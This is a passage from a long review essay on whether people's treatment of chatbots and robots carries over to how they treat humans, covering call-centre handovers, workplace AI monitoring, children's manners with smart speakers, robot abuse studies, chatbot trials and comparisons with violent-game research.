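The total number of angry calls to humans has fallen. But a worker who still takes 40 calls a day will now get 15 angry ones instead of 8, and may conclude that AI has made customers nastier. The Korean survey can't distinguish this change in the mix of calls from a real change in how customers behave.

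The people who take these calls are often women. In the Alibaba experiment, 19 percent of the workers were men, and The Korea Times' *When AI fails, women in Korea are left to pick up the pieces* (2026) links frustrated customers' venting to women's work. Crolic and colleagues cite earlier research in which customers directed more anger at female service staff than at male staff.

A harder mix of calls doesn't necessarily make the job worse overall. In the Alibaba experiment, workers with an AI agent got slightly higher ratings (by 0.09 points) on the chats they still handled alone, apparently because they could concentrate on them. In Carrier Management (2025), Gadi Shamia of Replicant, which sells AI for call centres, predicts that fewer but better trained and better paid people will handle the complex calls. But in the call centres he studies, O'Brady sees many workers on medication and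 more taking stress leave.

### Mistaken for a machine

Some customers are hostile because they don't believe the agent is human. The best-known case is that of Jessica Lindsey, who handles American Express accounts for the outsourcing company Concentrix and spoke to Bloomberg in 2025. In Bloomberg's story, as quoted by Slashdot, callers are already shouting when they accuse her of being an AI. They have just struggled to get past an automated system, and then they hear her read from a script that American Express approved.

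Lindsey, a Concentrix worker, coughs or giggles to prove that she is human, and has offered to say whatever the caller wants. Futurism reports that this often backfires and that such calls have sometimes left her in tears. Seth, who also works at Concentrix, had to answer questions about his fishing rod and felt the caller was testing him for glitches. Sarah, a government employee, is mistaken for AI three or four times a month. Slashdot mentions similar reports from Australia, Canada and Greece.

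These are anecdotes, mostly from one news story that other outlets repeated. They show that this happens and that it hurts the workers, but not how often it happens or whether the callers would have been polite to someone they recognised as human.

In two studies of live chat, with 172 and 375 participants, more than a third mistook a machine for a human or a human for a machine, according to the Institute for Public Relations. Participants trusted an agent less when they thought it was a machine, whether or not it was.

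The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers even when they work as well as humans* (2023) describes experiments by Noah Castelo in which customers who knew they were dealing with a chatbot were less satisfied than those who thought it was a person. A worker customers mistake for a bot may therefore get lower ratings for the same work, and at a company like Alibaba ratings can affect pay.

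It is less certain that workers who get lower ratings because they seem to be bots also get more abuse. Research mentioned earlier suggests that people swear more at chatbots than at people, so a worker who seems to be a bot is probably more likely to be sworn at. But a caller who demands "a representative" may just be using the words that get past a phone menu. Tangermann reports that in Parloa's poll, 43.9 percent of the people who tried to get around a bot said they had yelled "human" or "person". Callers who do this when a human has already answered are yelling at a worker, even if they only mean to get past a bot.

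### The people behind the product

Lisa's customers made the same mistake as Lindsey's callers, but the company encouraged it. Employees stepped in during 60.8 percent of the chats, and before the experiment the company had never told customers about them. When the chatbot couldn't handle a message, customers who hadn't been told about the employees saw a reply that began "One moment, please" and said that Lisa was looking for an answer. An employee then approved one of the chatbot's suggestions, edited it, or wrote a new reply.

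Gnewuch and colleagues showed a separate group of people a video of such a chat without any disclosure, and the viewers were nearly certain that no human had been involved (an average of 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 7). Tool framing can hide workers. People who type brusque keywords into a machine usually assume that they can't hurt anyone's feelings, but in these chats a person was often reading. The customers didn't know that the employees existed, so they weren't showing contempt for them, and they wrote differently once they were told.

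Alibaba's AI also depended on remote gig workers, who supervised every chat it handled while answering other customers themselves. The term "AI" hides their work, and it can also hide the people who label training data, remove disturbing content or operate robots from a distance. Most people in these other jobs never talk to users, so rudeness is less of a problem for them than pay and working conditions. But users are unlikely to ask about those conditions if they don't know the workers exist.

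### Employers who hand decisions to AI

A company can also make its own staff feel like replaceable parts. Shin, Choi and Kim (2025) studied this feeling, called organisational dehumanisation, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Human Resource Management (HRM)*. In three online experiments with nearly 700 people in total, participants imagined that either an AI system or a human manager was deciding on their promotion or reviewing their performance.

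People felt more dehumanised and less attached to the company with the AI. They were also more inclined to quit and more willing to punish the company, for example by warning others not to work there. The effect was stronger when the imagined company had a friendly, cooperative culture. Choi says in CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?* that using AI for major decisions in such a workplace "can feel like a betrayal". He predicts a much weaker effect if the AI only advises a human.

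People who imagine a decision may react differently from employees who experience one, especially employees whose human manager is unfair. The experiments also measured how workers feel about the company, not whether managers treat them worse. Zhang and colleagues found that people blame an AI less than a human for an unfair decision. That fits the experiments' results, since workers may forgive the software and blame the employer that chose to use it.

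A separate question is whether managing AI agents makes managers harsher to their human staff. In a study by Bernays and colleagues, supervisors wrote harsher emails after blaming ChatGPT than after praising it. But each supervisor wrote only one email, after two short tasks, so the study can't show how directing AI agents for months affects a manager.

Monitoring gives employers a more direct way to treat people like machines. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, uses an OpenAI model to score more than 50 aspects of staff calls about wills and estates, often with recently bereaved customers. Bot Mutiny's *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that managers receive pass and fail scores and use the data to analyse performance. An anonymous worker told the newspaper that the AI monitors "absolutely every word that you say". The Co-op says the AI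 is a support tool and does not make decisions. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reports that both staff and unions have objected.

O'Brady says some managers use AI transcripts to collect every mistake by an employee they want to fire. Even excellent workers make mistakes, so an employer with complete records can build a case against anyone. Some union contracts restrict this, and his team has studied workplaces in Germany and Italy where employers are allowed to monitor teams but not individuals. Scoring agents closely might also push them to stick to their scripts and sound more like the bots that callers are trying to get past.

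### What could help at the handover

In the experiment with Lisa, Gnewuch and colleagues tested something close to the transfer notice that Kim and McGill suggest. The notice slightly changed how customers wrote, but the researchers didn't measure insults, so it's unknown whether it protects staff from abuse.

More evidence supports announcing the human option at the start, but it is mixed. Huang and Dootson recommend the announcement because it made most customers less likely to be aggressive after a failure. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 customers, and 87 percent called access to a human essential when a company uses generative AI for support.

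But Lisa's customers wrote very slightly more negative messages when the welcome message mentioned human colleagues. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that people may vent more readily when a human might be reading, or lose patience with a bot sooner when they know someone better is available. The announcement also raised the number of employee replies from 0.74 to 1.03 per chat, because customers wrote in more natural sentences, which Lisa handled less well than keywords. Lisa dates from 2019, and current models handle sentences much better, so the increase would probably be smaller now.

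Alibaba's results suggest that humans should take over before the customer gets frustrated. Ratings fell by 0.52 points when workers stepped in on their own initiative, compared with 0.93 when the software reacted to frustration. But the workers chose which chats to take over, and some of those chats involved technical problems rather than angry customers. A fair test would have the software call for help earlier in randomly chosen chats.

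Passing on the case history would spare customers from explaining everything twice. The *Agent Survey Report* from UJET, which sells call-centre software, says that 65 percent of customers complain to agents on most or all calls about repeating what they told a bot. Because the respondents were agents, this is probably the share of agents who hear the complaint that often. The figure shows that repetition annoys people, but it doesn't show that a shared history makes them kinder. At Alibaba, workers took over within the same chat, and handovers of frustrated customers still went badly.

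A pause might let the customer cool down, but it could also backfire, because a customer who has already wasted ten minutes on a chatbot may resent waiting another minute. Gnewuch and colleagues put a 50-second delay into their online experiment, but only to make it seem that a human was replying. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested a pause as a remedy.

Companies can also change what happens before the handover. If Crolic and colleagues are right, a business that expects angry customers should send complaints to a plainly automated system that doesn't promise much, and use a chatbot with a name and face, like Jamie, only for calmer customers.

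## Do children carry habits from machines to people?

Children might pick up habits from machines more easily than adults do, because they are still learning how to talk to people. Walk (2016), a technology investor with a four-year-old daughter and an Echo, made a well-known complaint about this in *Amazon Echo Is Magical. It's Also Turning My Kid Into an Asshole*. The Echo, an Amazon speaker that runs Alexa, works whether or not the user says "please" or "thank you", and Walk doubted that a child could see why she was allowed to boss Alexa around but not a person. In Quartz's *Parents are worried the Amazon Echo is conditioning their kids*, someone else called the Echo "a box you speak to as if it were a person", but one that does not require social graces.

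In Motherly's *Amazon’s new Echo rewards kids for saying ‘please’ + ‘thank you’*, Simon Leggett of the research firm ChildWise says that practically none of the children his firm had talked to said "please" or "thank you" to their devices. That is an informal impression, but if it's right, most of these children get plenty of practice at giving commands without saying "please".

### Rewards for saying "please"

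Amazon and Google both announced politeness features in 2018. Amazon's rewarded children who said "please". Google's, called Pretty Please, reminded children to say "please" before the device would respond, according to the University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* (2018). Walk had asked for something similar, a children's mode that responded only to "Alexa, please".

The version that Google launched that November sounds gentler. A user who said "please" would often hear a reply such as "Thanks for asking so nicely," according to *7 ways the Google Assistant can help you survive the holidays* (Rincon, 2018). Rincon, who worked on the product at Google, wrote that the feature would encourage polite behaviour but gave no measurements of whether it did.

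To test a speaker's politeness feature, researchers could turn it on in randomly chosen homes and record how the children ask for things at dinner. This would be better than only counting how often children say "please" to the speaker, because parents mainly want them to be polite to people.

Features like Pretty Please can improve children's manners towards people only if children carry habits over from the speaker. Curt commands would do harm in the same way, so parents have less to worry about if children keep separate manners for machines.

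### The "bungo" experiment

Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested for carryover by teaching children a word that nobody uses. The 22 children were aged five to ten, and all had used an assistant such as Siri or Alexa. Each child chatted with a tablet character whose lines came from a hidden researcher. The character told the child that it sometimes spoke very slowly and that saying "bungo" would speed it up. Its speech then periodically slowed to about a fifth of the normal rate until the child said the word. Fourteen children said it the first time this happened, and the other eight needed one to three reminders.

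After that, nobody reminded them. Each child talked to a second character on the tablet, then to a parent, then to a researcher the child didn't know, and each one slowed down at some point. Parents also tried it at home and emailed a description of what happened. A few parents forgot to slow down, so the number of children varies.

| Who slowed down | Children | Said "bungo" | How they said it |
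|---|---|---|---|
| Second character | 22 | 17 (77%) | Matter-of-factly |
| Parent, in the lab | 19 | 13 (68%) | Mostly as a game |
| Parent, at home | 20 | 11 (55%) | Often as a shared joke, according to parents |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 22 | 4 (18%) | Three hesitantly, one confidently |

In a study by Hiniker and colleagues, most of the children used "bungo," a word they had learned from a machine, with a person within about an hour. Children wouldn't say "bungo" by chance, so the researchers didn't need a control group to know where the children had learned it.

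The children used the word differently with a parent, though. They said "bungo" flatly to the second character and went on with the conversation, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent were playful or affectionate. One girl told her slow-talking mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" A few children disliked the experience, including one who looked into the camera and asked, "Can someone help her?"

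With the researcher, most children just waited for her to finish her drawn-out questions. Some smirked or glanced at their parent, so they had probably noticed. Eleven children said "bungo" to their parent but not to the researcher, and at most two did the reverse. If the listener made no difference, this would be like tossing a coin 13 times and getting a split of 11 to 2 or one even more uneven. The probability of that is

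$$2 \times \frac{1 + 13 + 78}{2^{13}} \approx 0.02$$

where 1, 13 and 78 are the numbers of ways to get no tails, one tail and two tails. Even with so few children, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Saying "bungo" often meant interrupting. The tablet had rewarded the children for this, but they still sat politely through slow questions from a researcher they didn't know. Hiniker told GeekWire that they had taken "the socially safe route" with the researcher. If children automatically carried habits from machines into all their conversations, the researcher should have heard "bungo" about as often as the parents did. The children seem instead to have judged who would enjoy hearing it.

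This is a form of compartmentalisation, though it allows jokes with the family. It also fits older research that Hiniker and colleagues cite, in which children as young as two adjusted their speech for unfamiliar adults and bilingual children switched languages to suit the listener.

The experiment is less informative about everyday rudeness. Children can hardly say a word as odd as "bungo" to a stranger without noticing, but they may not notice leaving out "please". They may also have been less likely to speak up because the researcher came last, slowed down for only three questions or was conducting an interview. One session can't show what years of giving orders to a smart speaker would do. Hiniker accepts that assistants might still influence children in subtle ways.

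Younger children may be less selective. MIT Media Lab's *Alexa* reports that children as young as one talk to smart speakers, at an age when they can't yet tell fantasy from reality.

The experiment is still relevant in one respect. A person supplied the characters' lines, so the children were talking to something much more fluent than the Alexa of 2021 and closer to a current chatbot.

### Hitting a robot in a shopping centre

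*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, a 2015 paper by Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, describes children who persistently blocked a robot's path, insulted it, and sometimes kicked or punched it. The robot, Robovie 2, was patrolling a shopping centre in Osaka and politely asked anyone in its way to step aside. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, one child called it an idiot eight times.

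The abuse happened mainly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. Brščić and colleagues therefore programmed the robot to estimate the risk of abuse from how long someone had been interacting with it, how crowded the area was, and whether the people around it were taller than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot moved toward taller people or a busier area.

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children, aged five to nine, who had seriously abused the robot. Most had done it because they were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed abusing it. According to IEEE Spectrum, 74 percent described the robot as human-like and only 13 percent as machine-like. Half believed their behaviour was stressful or painful for it.

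Many of the children Nomura's team interviewed saw something like a mind in the robot and hit it anyway, so a belief that it couldn't feel anything doesn't explain all of the abuse. Adults, by contrast, seem to find abuse easier when they see less of a mind in a machine. The children may have wanted a reaction. However, the team interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so the results can't show whether they saw more or less of a mind in it than children who left it alone. The children may also have told the interviewer what they thought an adult wanted to hear.

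Whether a child abuses a robot seems to depend a great deal on what other children do. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* (Yamada, 2023) divides the process into four stages: approaching the robot, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. In 12 hours of data covering 522 children, a child was more likely to approach the robot when others were already there, and more likely to become physically abusive when another child was being physically abusive. A separate analysis of 363 children who had physically abused the robot linked severe abuse to others joining in or encouraging it. These are correlations, and may arise because rough children arrive together. But if the pattern is causal, children learn to abuse robots partly from each other, and an adult who steps in early might prevent most of the abuse.

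Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, studied milder behaviour in a laboratory. Twenty-three schoolchildren each met four versions of a patrolling robot, and the researchers' accomplice invited them to get in its way. On average, they blocked a calm version 4.65 times and a furious version, which raised its voice and swung its arm, 2.91 times. Versions that scolded the children or showed quieter anger made no clear difference. The furious version didn't clearly reduce the total time children spent in its way, partly because a few weren't deterred at all.

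Afterwards, 15 of the 23 said at least some of the robots seemed troubled, but only four said they felt sorry for them. One explained, "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity." Another said, "They are made, so they don't have a heart."

The Japanese studies measured how children treated a robot but not how they treated other children afterwards, so they aren't evidence of spillover. Nishiwaki and colleagues suggest that letting pupils abuse a robot at school could encourage bullying, but they didn't test this. Comparing children who hit robots with children who don't would have the same selection problem as the research on adults.

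### What children think machines can feel

Children can worry about hurting a toy even when they know it is a toy. IEEE Spectrum describes a radio programme that asked children to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby (a furry talking robot) upside down. They held the doll that way for a long time but quickly released the hamster. They knew the Furby was a toy, but it protested loudly and they worried that they were hurting it.

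In *Minds of Machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa, a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and a humanoid robot called Nao. According to Cosmos' *Be careful around the home*, the children thought Alexa was more intelligent than the Roomba and might get upset if someone was mean to it. They thought neither device could feel pain, and they didn't think the Roomba could do much thinking or feeling, but they still said people shouldn't hit the Roomba or yell at it.

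Children can therefore object to mistreating a machine without believing that it has much of a mind. Duke University quotes two ten-year-olds who thought yelling was wrong for different reasons. One thought it might break the microphone sensors, and the other thought the robot would "actually feel really sad". Flanagan and Kushnir are still studying how far children see this as a moral rule and how far they are protecting somebody's property.

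Many of the children in Osaka hit the robot even though they thought it could suffer, while the American children defended a vacuum cleaner they thought could hardly feel anything. One likely reason is that the American children were answering an adult's questions about right and wrong, while the children in Osaka were often with friends and without adults. What children say about mistreating machines is probably a poor guide to what they do in a group.

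Older children were less impressed by Alexa's intelligence and slightly more likely to find harming technology acceptable. According to Duke University, Flanagan suggests that children learn Alexa's limits through experience. For example, a child who asks Alexa a creative question and gets a useless answer may start to doubt that the conversation is intelligent.

Current chatbots, and toys that run on them, can answer many questions that the older Alexa couldn't. Children who grow up with them will see fewer failures that hint the machine has no mind, so they may believe it has one for longer. If Guingrich and Graziano are right, these children would then be more likely to treat people the way they treat the machine. This is a guess about children who are still small, and the answers of children who grew up with the older Alexa can't confirm it.

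### What worries parents

*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) describes an experiment on how parents react when a child mistreats a device. Because the pandemic kept the researchers from studying families in person, 332 parents of children aged 3 to 12 watched a video of a 20-year-old actress and imagined their own child behaving that way. She played an animal guessing game with a robot, smart speaker or tablet and got four answers wrong. In some versions she then gave up in disappointment. In others she swore at the device, shook or slammed it, or did both, and stormed out.

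Parents who saw the aggressive versions were much more concerned, averaging 4.15 on a five-point scale compared with 3.02 for those who saw the calm ones (d of about 0.9). They were also more inclined to reprimand the child (3.57 against 2.18) and to take the device away (3.42 against 1.98). Of those who saw aggression, 72 percent thought the actress had mistreated the device, compared with 12 percent of the others.

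The type of device made no clear difference to parents' concern, though Naggita had expected aggression towards the robot to concern them most. Parents felt less sympathy for the tablet than for the robot or the speaker, yet they didn't worry much less about a child who attacked it, so their concern seems to have been mostly about the child. When Naggita asked what bothered them, the most common answers were a lack of patience and perseverance (29.4 percent), poor emotional control (24.3 percent) and aggression or rudeness (23.8 percent).

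Some of the concern may have been that a child who slams a speaker on the table might break it, rather than about manners. Parents may also react differently to their own child than to an adult stranger in a video. And the experiment measured what parents fear, not whether children who swear at speakers become ruder to people.

### Courtesy without feelings

A parent who tells a child to say "please" to Alexa may also teach the child that Alexa has feelings. Ross (2026) raised the same problem for schools in *Should Students Be Polite to AI?*, after Anthropic announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. Ross, who trains teachers to use AI, no longer says "please" to it when working alone, but he still writes polite prompts in front of students because he wants them to practise courtesy. He worries that students will equate chatbots with people if schools punish abuse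 of a chatbot as antisocial behaviour.

Ross expects most schools to avoid the problem by using rules they already have. If a student spends an hour insulting the school's chatbot, the school can treat it as disruption or a waste of resources without taking a view on whether the chatbot minds. He recommends that teachers who also want to encourage courtesy explain its purpose.

The Roomba results suggest that such explanations could work, at least for rules against hitting and yelling. Parents already teach children not to slam doors without leading them to think that doors feel pain. "Please" is harder to explain this way because it normally acknowledges that the other person could refuse, and a child might reasonably ask why anyone should say it to a smart speaker that does what it's told.

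Telling children that being polite to Alexa is only practice could make the practice less effective. If habits carry over more strongly when a machine seems to have a mind, children who believe that Alexa appreciates good manners might learn more from being polite to it. But that belief is false, or at least unsupported, and it could also make them too trusting of what the machine tells them.

Researchers could measure this trade-off by randomly assigning classes that use a chatbot to three groups. They would tell the first group to be polite to it because this is good practice, tell the second to be polite because the chatbot likes it, and give the third no instructions about manners. A few months later, they would ask the children what the chatbot can feel and observe how the children ask classmates for help.

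Until someone does this, much of the advice to parents and teachers is opinion. Ross believes that habits practised on AI can carry over to people but cites no study showing that they do. Anmol Arora and Ananya Arora warned in a 2022 medical journal article that voice assistants could hinder children's social development, partly because a device doesn't correct a child who behaves badly, as a person usually would. The mechanism is plausible, but the article was a commentary, not an experiment. By contrast, the University of Michigan reported that many psychologists thought politeness to assistants mattered less than parents believed and might even be a distraction. It quoted Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who later worked on the "bungo" experiment.

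Hiniker and colleagues recommend that designers make the difference between machines and people obvious to children, for example by giving an agent a robotic voice. Their participants seemed to care about this difference, since several objected when a parent started talking like the tablet. But every child learned "bungo" from the same kind of character, so the experiment can't show whether fewer would have used the word at home if the character had been more robotic.

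## Do the effects last, or does venting at machines spare people?

Most of the experiments on spillover, with children and adults alike, lasted a single session, so they can't show whether the effect fades within hours or builds up with daily use. An effect that fades that quickly hardly matters outside the laboratory, but even a small one could matter a great deal if it builds up.

### How a brief effect could change

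Some of these effects may be passing moods. Others may come from priming, in which something people have just seen or done brings related thoughts to mind more easily for a while. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, suspect that priming explains most of the short-term effects of violent games. Someone who has just typed twenty commands to a chatbot may be quicker to give a command to the next person who walks in, but not to a friend that evening.

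Repetition could have the opposite result. Gu and colleagues expect small shifts to settle into stable habits when people repeat them often, though they say it is unclear how durable the effects are. A simple model shows how much depends on what survives overnight. Suppose each day's session with a chatbot makes a user harsher by d = 0.24, the size of the effect in the caption studies, and a fraction r of any accumulated harshness is left the next day. After many days, the user's harshness just after a session approaches

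$$0.24 + 0.24r + 0.24r^2 + \dots = \frac{0.24}{1-r}$$

If none of the effect lasts overnight, it stays at 0.24. If half lasts, it doubles to 0.48, and a week without chatbots would remove almost all of it. If 90 percent lasts, it reaches 2.4, and the average daily user would be harsher than 99 percent of people who don't use chatbots. Friends and colleagues would notice that change. So if the effect exists in daily life, either much of it fades overnight or later sessions add less and less.

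People could also react against the habit. A manager who catches herself sending a colleague a bare command may apologise, then take more care than she did before she used chatbots.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gap between two groups can also change because the comparison group changes. In the caption studies, people who thought they had worked with a human may have been in a good mood. If so, the gap would close as their mood wore off, without the AI group becoming any kinder.

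A single conversation with an AI can have lasting effects. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which an AI corrected people's misconceptions about psychology, and these people still did better than a control group two months later. But that AI was meant to change people's minds, whereas people don't use chatbots in order to become curt.

### Weeks with a chatbot

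In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof and did their activity an average of 6.6 days a week. The 155 who finished answered questions about their loneliness, friendships and sense of belonging, and said whether the activity had helped or harmed their relationships.

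The two groups did not differ clearly on any of these questions. The Replika group wanted company and support more than the other group did after one week and after two, but not after three (the week-one scores were 1.95 and 1.46 on a five-point scale). Because Guingrich and Graziano compared five outcomes at several points in time, this temporary difference could be due to chance. Psychologically vulnerable people did not report larger effects than others.

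With groups of 78 and 77 people, the trial had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if d was about 0.45 or more, so it would usually have missed one as small as the effect in the caption studies. It also measured how participants felt about their own social lives, and someone can be happy with her friendships and still be brusque with waiters. Ten minutes of small talk with Replika also gave participants little practice at giving orders, so the null result is more relevant to companion apps than to chatbots that people use as tools.

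Participants who saw more of a mind in Replika said it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52), and mostly for the better. This fits Guingrich and Graziano's theory that habits carry over more readily from a machine that seems to have a mind. However, these participants' answers about their social lives in general were no different from anyone else's. The word-game players also showed the same correlation, but more weakly (0.33), although Wordle gives people no social behaviour to practise. Some participants may simply have given stronger answers to every question.

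Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept using Replika or playing word games. Only 22 percent of the Replika users who replied had continued, compared with 62 percent of the word-game players. People who stop using a companion app can't build a habit from it, but people who use a chatbot at work may have to continue whether they enjoy it or not.

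In a larger study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic.

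On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the study had no comparison group that didn't use AI. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up slightly lonelier and slightly less sociable than those who spent less, even after adjustment for their loneliness and sociability at the start. The researchers didn't randomly assign how long people chatted, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have both stayed at home and talked to ChatGPT more.

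The randomly assigned voices are better evidence of cause and effect. Of the three versions, the engaging voice was the closest to a change in framing. Its users were slightly less lonely than text users and slightly more sociable, though the difference in sociability could be due to chance. Fang and colleagues adjusted these comparisons for time spent chatting, which the voice itself had increased, so even this evidence may be biased.

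Gu and colleagues treat the lower socialising among heavy users as indirect evidence that effects may accumulate, but accept that they cannot draw a causal conclusion without a control group. Even if ChatGPT did cause people to socialise less, that would not show that they treat others worse. Other studies of sociability conflict. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, described by Guingrich and Graziano, people who used chatbots for social and emotional conversations came to like spending time with others more. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that students who felt more supported by chatbots were later more anxious about social interaction, but the study was observational and relied on self-reports.

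None of these researchers watched how participants treated another person. Bernays and colleagues suggest a more relevant study, which would follow people over time to see whether habitually writing hostile prompts worsens how they communicate at work.

### Words that pass from chatbots to people

There is better evidence that chatbots have changed which words people use. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues published *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* in 2024 and have since extended their data to April 2026. They looked for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", in 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech. They estimated how often people would have used these words without ChatGPT by combining the usage trends of other words that had previously followed a similar path.

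Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than expected. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, but the increase was statistically convincing for only 13.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms for several objects, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud for an imaginary human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

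So people pick up language from a machine and use it with other people, often without realising. But this is weak evidence for norm leakage, because the people in this experiment copied the chatbot instead of repeating a habit of their own. Most chatbots are courteous, so anyone who copied their manners as well as their vocabulary would become more polite.

Saying "mug" instead of "cup" is also socially harmless, but a curt request can offend, and the other person's reaction gives the speaker a reason to stop. The children who learned "bungo" from a tablet mostly didn't use it with an unfamiliar adult, which suggests people are more selective when a habit could cause trouble.

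The spread of "delve", for example, later reversed. Its use peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15 percent below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below it in a general sample. By then many people knew the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer models had largely stopped overusing it. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed popular. If people came to associate a certain bluntness with talking to chatbots, they might avoid it with each other for the same reason.

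### The argument over violent video games

Researchers have studied a similar question about violent video games for decades, and they have data covering years. Most of it comes from studies that ask young people what they play and measure their aggression later. These studies usually report a correlation, r, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 when the link is perfect.

*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined such studies and found a small link. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) did the same with 28 samples covering about 21,000 young people and concluded there was no meaningful effect. The last column of the table gives the rough equivalent of each correlation in d.

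| Studies combined | Correlation (r) | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Prescott and colleagues, after adjustments | 0.078 | 0.16 |
| Drummond and colleagues, all samples | 0.059 | 0.12 |
| Drummond and colleagues, studies that cited no opposing evidence | 0.114 | 0.23 |
| Drummond and colleagues, studies that cited some | 0.032 | 0.06 |
| Drummond and colleagues, studies with more safeguards | 0.012 | 0.02 |

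The overall results are close, and researchers disagree mostly about what such a small correlation means. A correlation of 0.059 accounts for about a third of one percent of the variation in aggression. Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to support a meaningful effect, partly because flaws in a study can easily produce a correlation that size. One reviewer wanted a threshold of about 0.04, and another wanted about 0.2.

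Drummond and colleagues also say that Prescott and colleagues missed several studies and used some figures higher than those in the original papers. In Drummond and colleagues' own analysis, the link nearly disappeared in studies that took more precautions, such as using a standard measure of aggression or publishing the analysis plan in advance. This comparison was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the overall figure.

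Researchers also disagree about which factors to adjust for. Boys play more violent games and are more aggressive, so researchers need to adjust for gender. Adjusting for family conflict is harder to justify if gaming causes some of the conflict, because the adjustment would then remove part of the real effect. *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015) criticises an earlier analysis by Ferguson, one of Drummond's co-authors, for relying on adjusted figures without good reason. Results may also depend on who is studied. In some of their models, Prescott and colleagues found the strongest link among White participants and no clear link among Hispanic ones.

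Several researchers still think the effect is real. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* cites three meta-analyses that found harm, including one in which Anderson and colleagues called violent games a causal risk factor for aggression. Mathur and VanderWeele compared the competing analyses and concluded that they agree on "consistent, but small, detrimental effects", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*. The aggression in this research is also much milder than violent crime. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* notes that the APA linked violent games to aggression but not to crime.

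Drummond and colleagues found that the effects of gaming were slightly smaller in studies that followed people for longer. If the effects built up, they should have been larger in those studies. This is the most useful finding for AI because it is a reason to doubt that a small effect in the laboratory will grow with years of practice.

The comparison with games gives only limited reason to doubt carryover, because chatbots differ from games in ways that make it more likely. A request to a chatbot can be word for word the same as a message to a colleague, while shooting a character on a screen is nothing like what players do at work. Chatbots also answer like a person, and people use them for the same tasks they share with colleagues.

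### Cruelty to animals

People who are cruel to animals are more likely than others to be violent towards people. One explanation is that they start with animals, get used to causing pain, and move on to humans. Another is that a trait such as callousness or poor self-control leads them to hurt both.

If people move from hurting animals to hurting humans, cruelty to animals should usually come first, and it should predict violence better than it predicts offences like theft or drug dealing. If a general disregard for rules and for others explains the link instead, people who hurt animals should commit more offences of every kind, and some should be violent towards people before they ever harm an animal. Violent homes could also produce the link, since a child there may see adults hit both people and pets.

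If the same disposition leads people to hurt animals and later to be violent toward other people, cruelty to animals would be a useful warning sign without being a cause of the later violence. A teacher who learned that a pupil had tortured a cat would have good reason to worry about other children's safety, even if stopping the torture did nothing to protect them. Strait and colleagues' study of abusive tweets to robots has the same selection problem.

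The comparison with animal cruelty probably exaggerates the risk from abusing machines. An animal visibly suffers, so someone who tortures one has to ignore or enjoy its pain. Most people who swear at a chatbot believe it feels nothing, so their swearing is weaker evidence of bad character. In other ways a chatbot is more like a human victim than an animal is, because it can interpret insults and reply in words. People also use chatbots in ordinary work, so even those who aren't unusually cruel have many chances to lose their temper with one.

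### Ranting at a machine

If insulting a machine got rid of people's anger, it might spare whoever they would otherwise have taken it out on. The idea that people need to let anger out is old, and Freud compared anger to pressure that builds up until something releases it.

*Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) tested this idea with 600 students. Each student wrote a short essay on abortion and got it back with terrible marks and a comment, supposedly from another student, that read "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" One group then hit a punching bag while looking at a photo of the supposed critic and thinking about them. Another group hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and a control group sat quietly for two minutes.

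Everyone then rated their anger and played a game in which they could blast the critic with loud noise.

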